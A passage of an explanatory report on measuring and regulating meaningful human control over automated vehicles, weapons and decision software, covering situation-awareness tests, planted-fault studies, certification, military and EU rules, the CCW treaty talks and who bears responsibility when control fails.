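Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures situational awareness by freezing a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict. The screens go blank, and the participant answers questions that cover all three levels of awareness before the simulation resumes. A guard at the base with the automatic guns might have to say how many people are in the target zone, which car is behaving oddly for that road, and which will reach the stopping line first. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's record. SAGAT avoids the weakness that Wickens and his colleagues saw in the nuclear study, which asked only which readings were important.

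SAGAT requires a simulator because nobody can pause a real attack. It is also partly a test of memory, because the screens are blanked. A guard who cannot recall a car's speed may still know where to read it, which is sometimes enough. Even correct answers to every question don't show that the guard has control, because the stop button may be broken.

Another test is to ask people what the machine will do. An examiner shows the guard a situation, asks whether the guns will fire, and then runs the software to check the answer. The invented requirements for the gate set a pass mark of 18 correct predictions out of 20, but that mark means little unless the examiner chooses the exercises carefully. If the guns fire in only two of the 20, a guard who knows nothing about them can pass by always answering "no". If they fire in ten, a guard who guesses at random has about a one in 5,000 chance of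 passing. The exercises should also include known oddities, such as the way the guns aim at a predicted position when dust hides a car.

### Planting faults and timing responses

A tester can also plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags.

A reliable estimate requires many planted errors. Under the gate's requirements, a guard must notice a person in the target zone in at least 19 of 20 trials. A guard who scores exactly 19 could have a true success rate anywhere between about 75 and 99.9 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval), so the base might be relying on someone who misses one person in four. Testers also can't plant kinds of error they haven't thought of.

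When an overseer misses a planted error, the tester should find out why. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the overseer had the relevant information, noticed it, and interpreted it correctly. For example, training a guard to look harder will not help if a wall blocked the camera's view.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, combined planted faults with timing. In a simulator, 24 drivers repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a country road. The car controlled its own speed, so the drivers only steered. On each of eight automated trips, the car began without warning to steer into a motorcyclist's path, and would have hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. On half of these trips, the driver and the software both applied force to the steering wheel continuously (shared control). On the other half,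 the software stopped steering when the driver applied force and resumed after the driver relaxed (traded control).

Drivers reacted faster under shared control and stayed further from a collision. After each trip they also rated, from one to ten, whether they had had sufficient control. Higher ratings went with slower reactions, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. Complacency does not easily explain this, because drivers also felt more in control under shared control, where they reacted faster. George and colleagues suggest that a driver who reacts late has to make a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. An inspector who relied on the ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which drivers intervened promptly.

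George and colleagues predicted 15 links between drivers' ratings and their behaviour, and confirmed one. Drivers who had to resist the software's steering less felt that the car understood them better, although it was following a path recorded in advance and did not understand anyone. A manufacturer could therefore improve this rating by softening the software's steering, without making the car respond to the driver's intentions.

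George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the community around one Dutch university. The experimenters had warned them that the system might cause collisions, and every automated trip lasted less than two minutes and included an attempted collision. Drivers who encounter their first fault after months of commuting will probably react more slowly.

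### Asking whether people got what they intended

Planting faults tests control only when the right answer is known, and for many difficult decisions it isn't. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried other measures in a simulation of a hospital during a pandemic. Twenty-one people without medical training had to allocate three intensive-care beds and six ward beds among 16 patients, and send the rest home for treatment. They did this once alone and once with software in each of three roles: advising them, deciding about some of the patients, or deciding about all of them after receiving instructions.

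The researchers measured control in three ways. They asked participants how much control they had felt and how satisfied they were with a sample of the decisions. They asked a medical expert which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines. Finally, they compared the decisions with each participant's own views on whether age, gender, marital status and profession should count.

People's sense of control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, but compliance with the guidelines did. It was highest when the person and the software divided the patients and lowest when people worked alone. Overall, 54 per cent of decisions complied. The comparison with personal values failed because the scores were close to zero in every arrangement, even when the software had a model of the participant's values and made all the decisions. The researchers think their way of finding out people's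 values was unsuitable. They conclude that the three measures together offer a practical approach. This overstates the results, since only compliance distinguished between the arrangements.

Compliance is an imperfect measure too. There were too few intensive-care beds to follow the guidelines for everyone, so some participants sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to keep a bed free for someone sicker. An expert who judges decisions one at a time will count this as a mistake because it broke the guidelines for that patient, even though it helped participants comply better across the whole group.

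Good outcomes can also result from luck. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, which draws on a focus group, concludes that outcomes can help verify control, but that the level of control depends on the reasons behind those outcomes. If a robot spares a trapped person only because rubble blocked its way, nobody's control produced that result. An evaluator therefore has to ask the people in charge what they intended, preferably before they know the outcome. A real hospital should also ask patients and their families, who may disagree with both the doctor and the expert.

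### Scoring tracking and tracing

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and their colleagues have tried to make tracking and tracing measurable for automated driving. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, by Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, proposed a quantitative framework for human control. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* treats control as a function of components of the vehicle and the driver.

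For tracking, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* ranks people's reasons by how close they are to the car's behaviour. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, describes four kinds of reason: moral (respecting the rules), strategic (getting home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). If a driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should change lanes in a way that this driver finds smooth.

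Such a list makes part of the tracking condition testable. A researcher could run the same trip twice, once with a driver in a hurry and once with a driver whose passenger feels sick. If the car drives identically both times, it is not responding to the difference. But an overall score would hide conflicts between reasons. A car that obeys a driver who wants to speed scores well on the tactical reason and badly on the moral one, and somebody has to decide how much each counts. As Kozlovski pointed out, the tracking condition does not settle this.

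For tracing, *Realising Meaningful Human Control* uses an "evaluation cascade table" to find places where nobody could properly answer for what the car does. Any score for tracing has to be worked out person by person. Suppose a programmer scores five out of five for understanding a machine and one for accepting responsibility for it, while a commander scores the reverse. The team averages three on both counts, but neither person meets the condition. A better rule is to take each person's lower score and use the highest of these as the team's score, which here is one out of five.

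In the doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana defends the proposition that no system will ever be declared fully under meaningful human control. That is reasonable if control is a matter of degree, but an army deciding whether to use a weapon still needs a minimum standard of control.

### When review makes things worse

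A reviewer who catches most of a machine's mistakes may still do more harm than good by overturning correct recommendations. An evaluator has to count both the errors caught and the correct recommendations overturned. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 1 per cent are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 of the 100 errors but also overturns 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct recommendations, or 198.

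| Invented figures | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that go through | 100 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 | 198 |
| Total errors | 100 | 238 |
| Total cost, if a missed error costs ten times as much as a needless override | 1,000 | 598 |

Review more than doubles the number of errors, even though the reviewer accepts 98 per cent of the correct recommendations. To avoid adding errors overall, the reviewer could overturn no more than 60 correct recommendations, or about 0.6 per cent.

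Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. With these figures, it is worthwhile if a missed error is more than 3.3 times as bad as a needless override. If a missed error means that a hospital sends home a patient with a brain haemorrhage, and a needless override means an extra scan, the ratio may be higher than ten to one. Choosing the ratio is partly a moral judgement, so the organisation should do it openly and before it sees the results.

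Improving the machine's accuracy makes human review harder to justify. If 0.1 per cent of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, the same reviewer catches six of the ten errors but overturns about 200 correct recommendations. Review then does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than about 33 times as harmful as a needless override. A possible remedy is to let the reviewer refer doubtful cases to a colleague instead of overturning them. In the original example, the colleague would receive 258 cases, of which 60 were real errors, and could spend much longer on each case than someone reviewing all 10,000.

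An organisation often does not know which recommendations were wrong. It can audit a random sample, but 500 recommendations from the original machine would contain only about five errors, too few to estimate the reviewer's catch rate. It therefore needs to plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches, and to audit overturned recommendations to find out how many were right.

### Certifying the team

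A laboratory can test a machine alone, but the machine's results in use also depend on the people around it. Tests of Uber's software alone would have given the same results whether the car carried one employee or two. This is the argument for certifying the human-machine team instead of just the machine, an idea associated with the NATO workshop HFM-322. A team certificate would apply to a specific software version, setting, number of people and type of training.

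Aviation comes close to testing crew and aircraft as a team, since authorities certify aircraft and also license pilots to fly each type. But a mismatch between pilot and aircraft can go unnoticed when each is approved separately. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX, for example, did not include the faulty sensor. A test of the team would have to put ordinary crews through the whole failure.

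Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that certification should replace last-second human control. She wants certification at two levels. People would certify the legitimacy of a target and the conditions under which forces may attack it, and engineers would certify the weapon itself.

She points out that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and that pilots releasing weapons are busy and under stress. For fixed and well-mapped targets, she considers the Tomahawk cruise missile much more accurate than a pilot. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because intelligence officials had supplied the wrong coordinates and the target review had missed the mistake. A more careful pilot or a better bomb would probably not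 have prevented this.

The embassy bombing supports her view that the most important decisions come before launch. It also shows that certifying the weapon is not enough, because people can certify the wrong target. Her alternative is closer to human control than it sounds, since deciding in advance what a weapon may attack, and when, is prior control.

Cummings acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had worked out how to certify autonomous systems that must reason about uncertain surroundings. Engineers could not predict when image-recognition software would misidentify something, such as a bus lying on its side. Such software has improved greatly since then, but a commander cannot tell from a lower error rate which situations will cause the remaining errors.

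Certificates also expire, in effect, when what they cover changes. The cruiser Gettysburg might have passed a test with a working identification system and a well-practised crew, but by the night it shot down a friendly jet, it had neither. A software update can change a machine's behaviour overnight, and experienced staff leave. A certificate should therefore list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds.

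Retesting takes a long time, however. To be 95 per cent confident that a team makes a certain mistake less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without that mistake. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours with a real crew, and strictly the result applies only to that crew and that version of the software. An army that updates its software every month will have to use a shorter set of planted faults after most updates and save the full test for major changes. It will then know less about the current version than a reader of the certificate would assume.

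### Measures that do not exist yet

Researchers know much more about testing one person with one machine than about testing an organisation. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, which summarises a symposium with 180 participants from 28 countries, calls for robust measures of meaningful human control. *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, by Chiou and Lee, reports that a US Navy workshop put better measures of how well people and AI work together among its top research priorities. Chiou and Lee are developing a rubric for how well a machine anticipates and responds to a person's needs. It covers only one person and one machine, and they have not yet tested it with participants.

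An organisation could test its reporting system by planting a fault report. For example, a guard at the gate could report that the guns had lost track of a van, and an inspector could time how long the report took to reach someone with the power to change the software, then check whether that person acted. Validating this measure would require showing that organisations with bad scores later lose control more often. Serious accidents are rare, so this would take many organisations and years, and armies and companies would have to share records that they usually keep private.

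Tests under real workload are also lacking. The drivers in the simulator spent about 14 minutes on their experimental trips, and the people in the simulated hospital dealt with 16 patients at a time. None of them was at the end of a night shift or had a superior demanding faster decisions. Planting faults during ordinary work would be more realistic, and an office can do it fairly safely if someone removes the error before it has any effect. This is much more dangerous with weapons, because the crew of a working air-defence battery might fire at a false missile track planted on their screen.

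## What do laws and policies require, and who answers when control fails?

The Pentagon, the British Ministry of Defence, NATO and the European Union all have rules on human control. The rules cover design, testing and training, but none sets a minimum level of control that an inspector could measure. They mostly let the organisation that wants to use a system decide how much control is enough.

### The Pentagon's directive

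Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the setting. The directive's text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also contains more definite duties:

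- **Testing.** The weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
- **Limits.** It has to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator.
- **Display.** Trained operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and how to switch functions on and off.
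- **Training.** The armed services certify that operators have been trained, and periodically review whether the training still fits the weapon.

The duty to keep within limits partly deals with human decisions that go out of date before a weapon strikes. Drones that arrive too late to find a tank formation would have to stop or ask a human. But the commander sets the limits on time and area, so the duty does little if those limits are loose.

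Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment, not people, as targets.

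The exemptions cover much of what has gone wrong so far. The second would include a ship's Phalanx gun and probably a Patriot battery defending a base, although Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The first would probably include the sergeant's drone, because it attacks only trucks she has approved. The three officials would then never review her ten seconds. Exempt weapons still need testing, training and a legal review.

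The directive applies only to weapons. Software that only compiles a list of targets therefore seems to fall outside it, even if the list largely determines whom an army attacks. Just Security points out that in the war with Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon is fired, which challenges a policy built around the weapon itself.

In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as part of a wider order to speed up military use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The 90 days ended in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. Because the directive is the Pentagon's own policy, not a law, the Pentagon can change it without Congress. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to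 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the Pentagon moved to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

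Limits in a contract can take effect years before a treaty, and a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable. But these limits apply to only one supplier, and the customer can go to a competitor. A supplier may also be unable to check how an army uses its model on secret networks, and voters did not choose the supplier to decide how their country defends itself.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

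Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). It applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, so it also covers the decision-support software that the American directive seems to miss. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of each project, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". JSP 936 is an internal instruction, so the ministry has to enforce it on itself.

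NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the closest to control, means that people can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves. NATO leaves its members to apply the principles. Governability adds little for American forces, because the Pentagon adopted a very similar principle in 2020 and repeats it in Directive 3000.09.

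Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides which emergency patients to treat first. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's decisions, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

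Some of these measures may achieve less than the law's drafters hoped. Teaching people about automation bias only partly worked in Skitka's experiments, and adding a second crew member made no significant difference. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately, which may work better than having them check as a crew.

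The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied Article 14 to most of the high-risk uses it lists from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whether the original date still applies depends on what became of that proposal.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 therefore applies to a hospital's triage software but not to the software that labels trucks for the sergeant.

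### The talks on a weapons treaty

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting possible rules for autonomous weapons, according to its chair's remarks in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a UN transcript from September 2026.

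The *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with the laws of war. It prohibits using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, states should also restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and people should be able to deactivate it in time or rely on it to disable itself. Most of this is prior control, so an army could comply without anyone watching the weapon's individual attacks.

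Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft required human control without clearly prohibiting weapons that inherently lack it. The organisation also wanted the group to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. The July 2026 draft again included such requirements, which ICRC (2026) welcomed as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The group changed the text again before adopting it on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

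Hours before the adoption, the chair clarified which weapons the text covers, according to a United Nations transcript. If an attack's planners have picked out a particular formation of tanks, that is a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon a category, such as armoured vehicles, and the weapon determines which objects fit that category, it counts as autonomous. The classification depends on the weapon's capabilities, not its designers' intentions. Anduril's Altius drone would therefore seem to count even when an operator approves every attack, whereas the Pentagon's categories depend on how a force uses the weapon.

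The agreement on control was weaker than the wording suggests. At the same session, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia told the later meeting that human control is important but that states should decide its form. If each state may decide this for itself, the text adds little to existing law.

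The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. On 21 November the members instead gave the group two more years to draft an instrument, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. They will decide whether it is binding after it is drafted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifies how much control they require.

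### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, compared what 41 policies expected of people with research on how people actually work with algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising software that a government should not be using. Suppose a welfare office buys a program that wrongly flags honest claimants as frauds. The office can tell its critics that an official signs every decision, and it can blame the official when a decision is wrong.

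Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. The welfare office would first have to justify using an algorithm for these decisions at all, and provide evidence that its officials can oversee the program as planned. It would then have to let the public review that justification and evidence, and could adopt the program only after democratic approval. At present, critics often have to prove that oversight has failed, usually without access to the records they need.

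One reply is that people can oversee machines under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues set out those conditions, and feedback seemed to help the programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks oversight never works, but a weaker one to Green, because an office that can create the right conditions should also be able to produce the evidence he asks for.

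Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant can explain to an official that a suspicious payment was a loan from her sister, and she knows whose decision to appeal against. She may value this even if the official is no more accurate than the program. But an official who has 30 seconds for each file doesn't have time to hear her explanation or make a better decision than the program.

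The proposal also has drawbacks. A small office may be unable to afford a proper trial, and delay can hurt people if the program would have made fewer mistakes than the officials do now. The office should therefore compare the program and its overseers with present practice. Green's second, public stage would be hard to apply to weapons, since an army cannot publish how its missile defences choose targets. The Pentagon's senior review resembles his first stage, because a weapon's sponsors must satisfy the reviewers before going ahead. But the reviewers belong to the same department as the sponsors, and many weapons are exempt. A legislative committee with access to secret test results could come closer to the second stage.

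Shifting the burden of proof is the most persuasive part of Green's argument, and it doesn't depend on his pessimism about people. The organisation that wants to use a machine controls the records and the tests, so it can find out far more easily than anyone else whether its overseers catch mistakes.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary lift can foresee what it will do. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its user may be able to predict its behaviour, so it seems unfair to hold either responsible. Matthias thought that society must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what they do.

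Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they warned that the machine might choose its own targets. The more independently the machine acts, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

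Both arguments give too little weight to the decision to use the machine. A commander who launches a weapon knowing she cannot predict what it will do takes a reckless risk and can be blamed for it, much as a drunk driver can. The UN group's December 2025 draft takes this approach by prohibiting weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, which makes a weapon's unpredictability a reason to blame the commander who uses it.

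In the remaining case, a commander had good evidence that a weapon was safe, but it still did something terrible. Perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a well-maintained brake fails without warning. Sparrow would answer that killing people requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. But human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, so his standard would rule out much of ordinary warfare too.

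### Many hands and missing explanations

In many real accidents, so many people each contribute a little that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the whole. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. The accident involving Uber's test car in Tempe is an example, because nobody was required to assess the combined effect of decisions that different people had made. Better prediction of the car's behaviour would not have solved that problem.

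Verdiesen and colleagues are more concerned with accountability, the duty to explain oneself to a forum. Even when it is obvious who made the decision, an army can fail at this because the weapon kept no usable record, its operators never understood it well enough to explain what it did, or there is no independent body to ask. The UN draft partly addresses the first two problems by providing for understandable displays, training and the investigation of incidents. But it requires only "effective internal mechanisms" for investigation, so each state would still judge its own forces. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the measures that help users understand a weapon, and argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

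### Who was prosecuted after Tempe?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expects blame to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, an operator who had only limited control protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

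The aftermath of Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe largely fits this pattern. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The managers who had removed the second employee and the engineers who had delayed the braking faced no charges.

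The driver was partly at fault, however. She was watching a video, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. Her case supports Elish's view of where blame lands more than it supports the idea that the person blamed did nothing wrong. Criminal law also makes the driver likely to be blamed, because a prosecutor can easily show that one driver looked at her phone. It is much harder to show that one engineer or manager committed a crime when each made a defensible decision that relied on somebody else.

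Companies sometimes pay when control fails. Cruise was fined over its false report to the federal road-safety agency, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to deceive the US aviation regulator about the 737 MAX. Prosecutors also charged one of Boeing's technical pilots, whom a jury acquitted in 2022. Both companies' cases concerned what they had told regulators, and neither established that it is a crime to design a system that leaves people without enough control.

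### Does command responsibility close the gap?

Many military lawyers see less of a gap, because the law already holds commanders responsible. A commander who orders an attack answers for that order whether she sends a bomb or an autonomous drone. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are also criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A court could judge a commander for sending a weapon into a crowded town without asking how it recognises fighters, or for using it again after hearing that it had attacked ambulances, even though the machine chose the targets.

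This probably covers most cases in which someone deserves punishment, but it does not fit machines perfectly. Command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates, and a machine cannot commit a crime because it has no criminal intent. Prosecutors would therefore have to rely mainly on what the commander herself did. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so a merely careless commander might escape conviction, as she might with an ordinary bomb.

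Responsibility is harder to assign when time passes between a commander's approval and the attack. In the example of the drones sent against a tank formation that then scatters, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the formation as a target would answer for unlawful attacks on individual tanks. An army could reduce this doubt by requiring her to state before launch whether the drones may keep searching for tanks if the formation scatters. If she permits it, she has accepted the risk of unlawful attacks. If she forbids it and they search anyway, the fault probably lies with whoever built or tested them.

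Those people are often outside the chain of command, which is a more serious limit. Overly broad classification criteria contributed to the loss of the Tornado, and a commander in the field may not know such criteria, let alone be able to change them. A state can still have to answer for its armed forces even if no court finds an individual guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Payments like this compensate the victims, but a state can make them without finding out which display, rule or training course needs to change.
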